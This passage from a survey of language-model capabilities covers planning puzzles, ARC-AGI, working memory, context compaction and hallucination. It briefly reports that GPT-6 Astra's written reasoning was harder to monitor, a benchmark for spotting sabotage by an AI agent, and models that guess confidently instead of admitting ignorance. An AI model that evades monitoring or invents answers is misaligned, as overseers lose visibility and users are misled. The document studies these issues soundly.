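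o1-preview's success also depended on the kind of problem. In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave it about ten problems in each of six planning domains. It solved all the problems about blocks and about changing tires, and 90% of those about robots carrying balls between rooms with grippers. It solved none in the other three domains, which involved mixing cocktails, painting floor tiles and building structures from blocks. It failed the cocktail problems mostly by breaking rules, such as filling a glass when neither of the robot's hands was free. In the tile problems, a robot can't step on a tile it has painted, so it can trap itself. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten tile problems by making illegal moves. o1-preview broke the rules in only three, but couldn't find a complete plan in the other seven.

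### Planning since o1

Language models can now solve some of the tile problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including tile painting. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The paper also compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the field's 2023 competition. Disguised versions of the problems replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

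| System | Solved in plain wording | Solved in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the table, but these results already weaken the claim that language models can't plan. GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems once the words were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 25 of the 45 tile-painting problems in their original wording, four more than Scorpion Maidu.

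Recognizing familiar domains despite the disguise explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized Blocksworld, tile painting, a box-pushing game and a transport problem from their structure alone, so it could have used remembered strategies in those four domains. It never recognized the other four. If recognition had produced the high score, Gemini should have lost many more solutions in the domains it didn't recognize. It lost seven in each group, out of 104 in the recognized domains and 141 in the unrecognized ones.

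Weaker models' performance still depends on how a problem is worded. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time, while keeping the blocks, rules and shortest plans the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names and 40% with all the names replaced. The test isolates the effect of wording, but with only 40 problems the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

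Finding a valid plan is easier than finding the shortest one. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems where certain goal blocks, buried in different towers, had to form a new tower. The shortest plan takes two actions to clear away each covering block and two to place each goal block except the bottom one, which stays where it is:

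$$C = \sum_{b} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*. If three goal blocks have two, four and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also did so when the researchers rewrote the task as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, although it began to fail occasionally at about 90 goal blocks and failed constantly after 150.

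A simple procedure solves these problems, so the result mostly shows that the model can follow one for a very long time. When each tower held two goal blocks, the procedure no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still found valid plans about as often, but they were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Project managers face this second kind of problem more often, because tasks that share a resource get in each other's way. An employer may still accept the longer plans, depending on what the extra work costs.

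Conventional planners are still better than language models at block puzzles. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of Valmeekam and colleagues' problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, whereas o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems. But a conventional planner needs a formal description of the problem, and most work arrives as emails and half-finished documents. A language model can read those and could pass the formal part to a planner.

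### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down once problems become complex enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, two groups of checkers on a line trade places. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocksworld.

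The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without long reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm hardly improved their results.

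Alex Lawsen quickly wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Its first objection is that some of the answers were too long for the models to output. The Apple team asked for every move, and a tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 32,767 for fifteen disks. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model would have fewer than two tokens for each move, so no model could have passed, however well it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models produced one.

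The second objection is that some of the river puzzles have no solution, because a boat for three people can't take six or more pairs across under the rules. The Apple team included such cases and counted them as failures.

The second objection is correct, and those results should be thrown out. The first explains less than it seems to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. At around ten tokens per move, the answer would have fit easily. Douglas and Bricken gave a better explanation for failures at long tasks, which is that small chances of error at each step add up. A model that doesn't correct itself has to make each move correctly about 99.93% of the time to complete all 1,023 moves in half its attempts. Few people would manage that by hand either, and a sensible person would write a program instead.

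The river puzzle is better evidence for Apple's claim. Claude almost always solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs that can be solved in only 11. The Apple team suspected that the model had seen few examples of larger river crossings because they are rare on the web. This fits the 2024 Blocksworld results, in which familiarity mattered as well as difficulty.

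Later evidence has weakened the claim of a fixed limit. Corrêa and colleagues found that models produced many valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro began to fail occasionally as problems grew but still solved some much larger ones. Accuracy does fall with problem size in all of these experiments, and a model's success on a small problem is weak evidence that it will solve a large one. But this is far from enough to show that the reasoning was an illusion.

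A good employee who receives an impossible assignment says so. The Apple team didn't set out to test this skill, though Lawsen pointed out that some of its river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it in o1-preview by adding a contradictory goal to 100 block problems, such as having each of two blocks on top of the other. The model recognized 27% of them as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54%. When the problems were disguised with random strings, it recognized only 16%, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Those figures are from 2024, so it would be useful to repeat the test on current models.

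### ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now a series called ARC-AGI, avoid familiar problems altogether rather than disguising or enlarging them, as the block-puzzle tests do. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small colored grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 o1-preview solved only 21.2% of a public set, according to *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. That December a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on a non-public set, using an enormous amount of computing power.

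ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on context. For example, a shape's color may determine how it should move. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, also holds a contest in which programs must solve hidden puzzles on limited hardware without internet access. The winning score was 24.03% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, earning the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%.

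These two versions give the solver all the information at the start, but ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, requires the solver to find it. An agent enters a simple game without being told the rules or the goal. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colors and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to try actions, guess what the shapes are and what counts as winning, and revise guesses that fail. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number that people needed on first seeing the game, so an agent can't do well by trying everything. A score of 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

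Frontier models scored 0.51% on the hidden games in March and 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. People can solve all of the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, also with software that preserved its earlier reasoning.

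The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep. With the standard software, Astra started each step with only the notes it had chosen to write. The other setup also kept its reasoning from previous steps and condensed it when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

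Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure instead. Their software had the model write each game's rules as a program, use the program to predict what would happen, and revise it whenever a prediction was wrong. They used Claude Opus 4.8, switched to Fable 5 on games where Opus did poorly, and scored about 99% on the public games. Taking the better result for each game inflates the total somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a score that high. Some earlier failures that looked like poor reasoning happened because the model couldn't remember what it had already worked out. An employer would let a worker keep track of the reasons for decisions, so the higher scores are more relevant to the remote worker standard.

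Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used the same approach with a smaller open model, compressed to run on limited hardware. The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable pieces of code. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-3 contest, without any training on the games it played. Frieder found no single component that explained the result.

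Memorized answers can't easily explain these results, because the developers couldn't see the hidden games. Practice may still have helped, since the companies knew the format and could have built similar games for training. That would be fair preparation if the skill carries over to other unfamiliar situations, but the score doesn't measure that.

ARC-AGI-3 also comes closer to science than Blocksworld does, because an agent goes through several steps of the research process: it forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it. But each game was designed with a simple rule and a goal that people would be able to find. Kelvin had no similar guarantee that he could work out the age of the Sun from the physics of 1862. An experiment in the games also takes only one action and gives its result at once. All the relevant evidence is on one grid, so the games barely test Fodor's problem of noticing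 that a fact from a distant field matters.

### Easy questions, and the difference between thinking and seeing

Models that do well on hard puzzles sometimes get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Others are text puzzles about sorting, following instructions or noticing a false premise. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of recent models had answered wrong. Each question belongs to a set of four that differ in details such as names or layout.

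The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also wanted to know how often a model would be right every time, so they asked each question six times. If a model is right $c$ times out of six, the probability that four attempts chosen at random are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

If one of a model's six answers to a question is wrong, the probability that four chosen at random are all correct falls to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

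Random slips can explain only some of the errors, because errors cluster on certain questions. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row about 61% of the time. The clustering makes the real figure much higher. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but models had little trouble with the other three.

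The human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' first-try scores, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four raters solved. Neither the raters nor the models used tools. Each rater answered a question only once and never saw the variants, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 86% and doesn't show that people are more reliable. The questions also aren't a random sample of everyday tasks, because the researchers chose ones that models had failed.

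Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects. Before the final selection, people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right.

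More reasoning also helps much less on visual questions than on mathematical and rule-following ones. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency dropped from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. It seems more likely that the necessary visual detail never reached the model's reasoning in usable form than that the model reasoned poorly about it. If the visual mistakes were mainly reasoning failures, more reasoning should have corrected more of them.

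Most of these errors are weak evidence about central cognition, because Fodor separates it from perception. They still matter to an employer, since an assistant that misreads a chart will produce a bad report no matter how well it reasons, and remote work often involves charts, scans and screenshots. Tools might help by letting an agent enlarge part of an image or get the numbers behind a chart. Kelly and colleagues didn't allow tools, so their results don't show how much tools would help.

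Some of the remaining errors are failures of reasoning. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. This is the old problem of models recalling an answer instead of reasoning. It is now rare, occurring in less than 1% of all the answers in the study, but it could cause serious mistakes in a job where a new contract looks almost exactly like the last one.

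The gap between models' performance on reasoning tests and on visual tests is also closing. GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on 90.2% of the visual families and 88.9% of those that test reasoning and language. The second figure comes from only 18 families, so failing two and getting the rest right every time would give the same score.

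## Laboratory tests of working memory

GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its software preserved its earlier reasoning. To keep track of their reasoning, people rely on working memory, the small store of information they hold in mind and change while thinking. For example, someone adding 38 and 47 mentally has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens.

### The human store

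The psychologist George Miller observed in the 1950s that people can repeat back about seven items, partly by grouping them. Someone who recognizes the FBI and the CIA, for example, can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two items instead of six. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites evidence that the limit is about four when experimenters minimize grouping and help from long-term memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two competing explanations for the limit. Some psychologists think people have a fixed number of slots and guess about whatever doesn't fit. Others think people spread a limited resource over any number of items, so each memory becomes less precise as the number of items grows.

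People trying to remember a long list of words often forget which word went where, even when they still remember the words. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. With longer lists, people more often gave a different word from the same list, but they hardly ever gave a word that wasn't on it.

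A standard test of working memory is the n-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter n places earlier. To do this, they have to keep updating the letters they hold in memory, adding each new one and dropping the oldest. In the 2-back version, the last letter of K, R, T, R is a match, but the last letter of R, K, T, R is not, because the earlier R is three places back. Psychologists call a letter like this a lure, and people wrongly answer "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters.

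### What does this work in a language model

A language model has three mechanisms that function similarly to this store, but no single equivalent. Activations, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass, can hold intermediate results that never appear as text. Attention lets the model use anything in its context window. A chain of thought lets it write down a result and read it later.

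| Store | Size | How long it lasts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working memory | About four groups of items | Seconds, unless the person keeps rehearsing | Mixing up items on the current list |
| Activations | Thousands of numbers per token in each layer | One pass, though attention can read some of them later | The problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out |
| Context, read by attention | Up to about a million tokens | Until the software clears it | Mixing up similar items, or missing a change |
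| Written chain of thought | Often tens of thousands of tokens | Until the software drops it | An early mistake carries forward, or the model runs out of room |

The size of a model's context window isn't directly comparable to the size of human working memory. A million-token window is more like having several long books open on a desk than holding a million things in mind. *ATLAS* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how much text a model accepts, what it can do with that text, and how fast its performance falls as the text gets longer.

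### Picking one item out of many similar ones

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) applied the n-back task to a language model, which did poorly even at 2-back and 3-back. This was strange because every letter was still in the model's context. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that some errors came from models doing the wrong task. Weak models gave answers that fit a different value of n, while GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and then drift as its mistakes accumulated.

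Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, largely removed that problem by giving models three solved examples and showing them the right answer to every earlier letter. The 15 models were small open ones, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The study measured how well each model told matches from non-matches with a standard statistic,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

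where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and a model that answers "match" to 84% of matches and 16% of non-matches scores about 2. The median fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, models typically answered "match" to 79% of the lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

The models' activations usually contained the information needed for the right answer. A simple classifier that read them could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly at 2-back, even on most of the lures that the models got wrong. Gong then weakened the traces of every earlier letter except the relevant one. This improved $d'$ in 42 of 43 comparisons and raised the largest model's 3-back score from 1.60 to 3.38. Sharpening attention had almost no effect. So the models' errors came mainly from interference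 between similar items, much as in Oberauer's experiments with people. However, Gong's models had to answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model could write out the last few letters first.

Other tests also find that models store more than people but cope worse with distraction. In *CogBattery* (2026), models recalled an average of 13.5 words from a 16-word list on the first try, compared with 7.2 for people. On a text version of the Stroop task, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% when the name of one color appeared in another color, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The difference between models and people was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

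Out-of-date information causes similar interference. For example, someone might ask a model for a supplier's latest price from a file that records 50 successive prices. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models' accuracy on this kind of question fell with the logarithm of the number of old values, so going from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The length of the context didn't explain the decline, and instructions to ignore the old values helped little.

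The best models are now much better at telling similar items apart. In a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, which requires keeping track of the order of the requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3% for Astra on conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

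### Information spread through a long context

Most models still become less accurate as their input gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and all of them lost accuracy when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. *General Decision Models* (2026) found losses between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens in three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. Models also struggle for reasons other than length. When *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made its synthetic tasks harder but kept them at 128,000 tokens, frontier models that had done well on the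 easier versions did badly.

Finding a fact is also easier than working out the current state of something that keeps changing. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a long written version of the game where someone hides balls under cups and moves the cups around. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The text lists one swap after another, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up.

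In texts of 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at finding facts, but they often did no better than simple guessing strategies on the cup task and on similar tasks about piles of coins and orders in a market. A person with pen and paper could solve the cup task by ignoring the other 99 tables and updating three positions. If a swap takes about 15 tokens to describe, the text contains roughly 34,000 swaps, of which about 340 are on the relevant table. A model that tracked each of those swaps correctly 99.9% of the time would track all 340 correctly only about 71% of the time.

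Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and limited reasoning models to about 16,000 tokens of thinking. Some open models wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens. Doubling the limit didn't help much, which suggests that running out of tokens wasn't the only problem. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

LEAPS also tests whether models can learn patterns, such as the habits of a rock-paper-scissors player. Strong models improved at first when given more games to learn from, but performance usually fell at longer lengths, even though more games should make the task easier. In a task about market data, one open model found that the answer matched the last number in two examples, treated this as the rule, and ignored the other examples.

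### Problems solved without writing

To measure what activations can do, researchers have to stop the model from writing anything down. Think Fast, a 2026 suite of tasks, does this by asking for an immediate answer. In September 2026 its creators ran 37 of their benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Most of the benchmarks require an answer of a single token, and the model produced no hidden reasoning. These are some of the scores:

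| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup task resembles the pointer chains in the arguments about transformer depth. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error, so its activations must have carried the intermediate results or some equivalent shortcut. A fixed number of layers still limits how much thinking a model can do in one pass, but the limit evidently allows a lot.

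The researchers summarize such results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. They estimate Astra's time horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models' time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

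The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the suite, scoring at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Estimating a horizon requires both tasks that the model mostly solves and longer tasks that it mostly fails, but the suite had too few tasks that take people hours. Fitting a curve to the real data gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

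When a reader asked what justified the assumption, the researchers replied that Astra already failed many much shorter puzzles and was unlikely to solve a 32-hour problem without writing anything down. This is reasonable, but the choice of how many imaginary benchmarks to add was partly subjective. Adding only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave an estimate of 43 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks and adding none gave about 9 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

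Astra beat or equaled GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 points higher across the whole suite, so the improvement itself doesn't depend on imaginary tasks. But a single horizon can't show how much performance differs between tasks. Among the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable figure, horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions, with a median of two to three minutes. Astra's horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half, even though Astra would succeed half the time on much longer tasks.

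Meaningless text can help too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the most likely explanation is that each extra token lets the model do more computation before it answers.

An agent can usually write as much as it needs, so the ability to reason without writing out each step should affect its speed and cost more than which problems it can eventually solve. It also leaves less for a supervisor to read. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.

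### Summaries and notes

A job that lasts long enough will fill any context window. Most scaffolds then use compaction, in which the model summarizes its work, the software clears the context, and the model continues from the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that an agent reliably completed and compressed the agent's context to a tenth of its size partway through. The agent then finished only 46.0% to 68.5% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) also found that changing only the summary writer made a large difference. It trains the agent to write better summaries by rewarding the agent when the whole task succeeds.

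Compaction did much less harm in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on a small set of long tasks, including reproducing machine learning papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although GPT-5.4's context was typically compacted more than a dozen times per run at the lower setting. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper tasks. Salle and colleagues attribute the newer models' stability partly to the tasks, because the agents' progress was in files they could reopen.

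The rules of a task had no such backup. The program-building task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing, even though the model was told to include constraints in its summaries. Summaries of 44 real coding sessions had the same problem. They left out 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An assistant with this weakness might finish a report perfectly but send it to a client even though the manager had said to wait.

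A scaffold could easily solve part of the problem by copying the user's instructions word for word into every new context, but deciding which casual remarks were standing instructions is harder. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can also keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This prevents permanent loss, but it helps only if something prompts the model to search. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete earlier context to a file, agents did no better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the paper tasks.

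A larger context window has some value even when an agent has files. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. The paper tested Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens and found that the larger window helped it retain what it had learned during the task.

Working memory therefore no longer sets a firm limit on how long a job can be, but it still causes mistakes. An agent that keeps a company's books can read the current balance in the ledger instead of reconstructing it from thousands of transactions, and a short program would solve the cup task exactly. Written records help an account manager less, because the only sign that a client has changed their mind may be a remark that the manager never wrote down.

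## Recall of facts, lasting memory and the overall ability profile

A new account manager arrives with years of general knowledge and then learns about the clients on the job. A language model has far more general knowledge than any person, but it doesn't add to that knowledge by working, because its weights normally stay fixed. Four abilities matter here: recalling a fact, such as the year a law took effect; recognizing that it doesn't know a fact; combining two facts it learned separately; and retaining something it learned yesterday. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another.

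### Recall and invented answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests the first two abilities together. Models work from memory to answer difficult questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it.

When the test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader with 44, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had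 become too easy. Leaked answers probably don't explain it either, because scores across 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the secret ones.

Researchers call a confident, plausible and false answer a hallucination. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, while two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third lowest, at 8%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this can happen because a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is.

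Companies' own figures need similar care. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). It also changed the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra did much better than Sol in both versions, but the size of the changes shows that these rates depend a lot on how they are measured.

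### Why models guess

A model may guess when it doesn't know something instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (March 7 or July 3), June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

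Their explanation starts with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Now suppose that someone uses the model as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that can't separate true birthdays from false ones will do badly as a classifier, and it will also produce false birthdays when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

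$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid and invalid statements. The fraction is the ratio of valid to invalid statements, which for a birthday is about 1 to 364. The last term, $\delta$, measures one way the model's probabilities can be off and is usually small after pretraining. If the classifier does no better than chance, err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half, and nearly every birthday the model produces will be wrong. A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to invent answers for at least 20% of all birthdays.

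Posttraining could teach the model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for admitting ignorance. The effect is visible in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

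| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first. Most people would rather work with the other model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

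$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 50%, a mistake costs one point, which is the rule that Artificial Analysis uses. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine. Under that rule, Fable 5.2's current answers would earn roughly 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and a model that never answered anything would beat it. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if someone told it about the penalty. That would be worth testing, because an accountant and a brainstorming partner should have very different targets.

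*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for invented answers. One is a proof that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. The other is evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which posttraining then reinforces. A model can still decline a question it would get wrong, so OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable. Better exam scoring wouldn't fix the raters' preference for agreement.

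A model also has to detect when it lacks an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o, perhaps because it could use its reasoning to recognize gaps in its knowledge. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined only 1%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model may detect its own uncertainty and still guess because guessing has been rewarded.

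An agent at work can search for answers, which reduces how often it invents them. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the same scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. This is a problem for an employer when no document answers a question about the company's own affairs, because the agent may guess where a good assistant would ask a colleague.

### Combining facts learned apart

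The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models usually answer such questions correctly when they write out the steps, but often fail when they have to answer at once, even if they can recall each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may identify the connecting person in its early layers and then not use the result in later ones.

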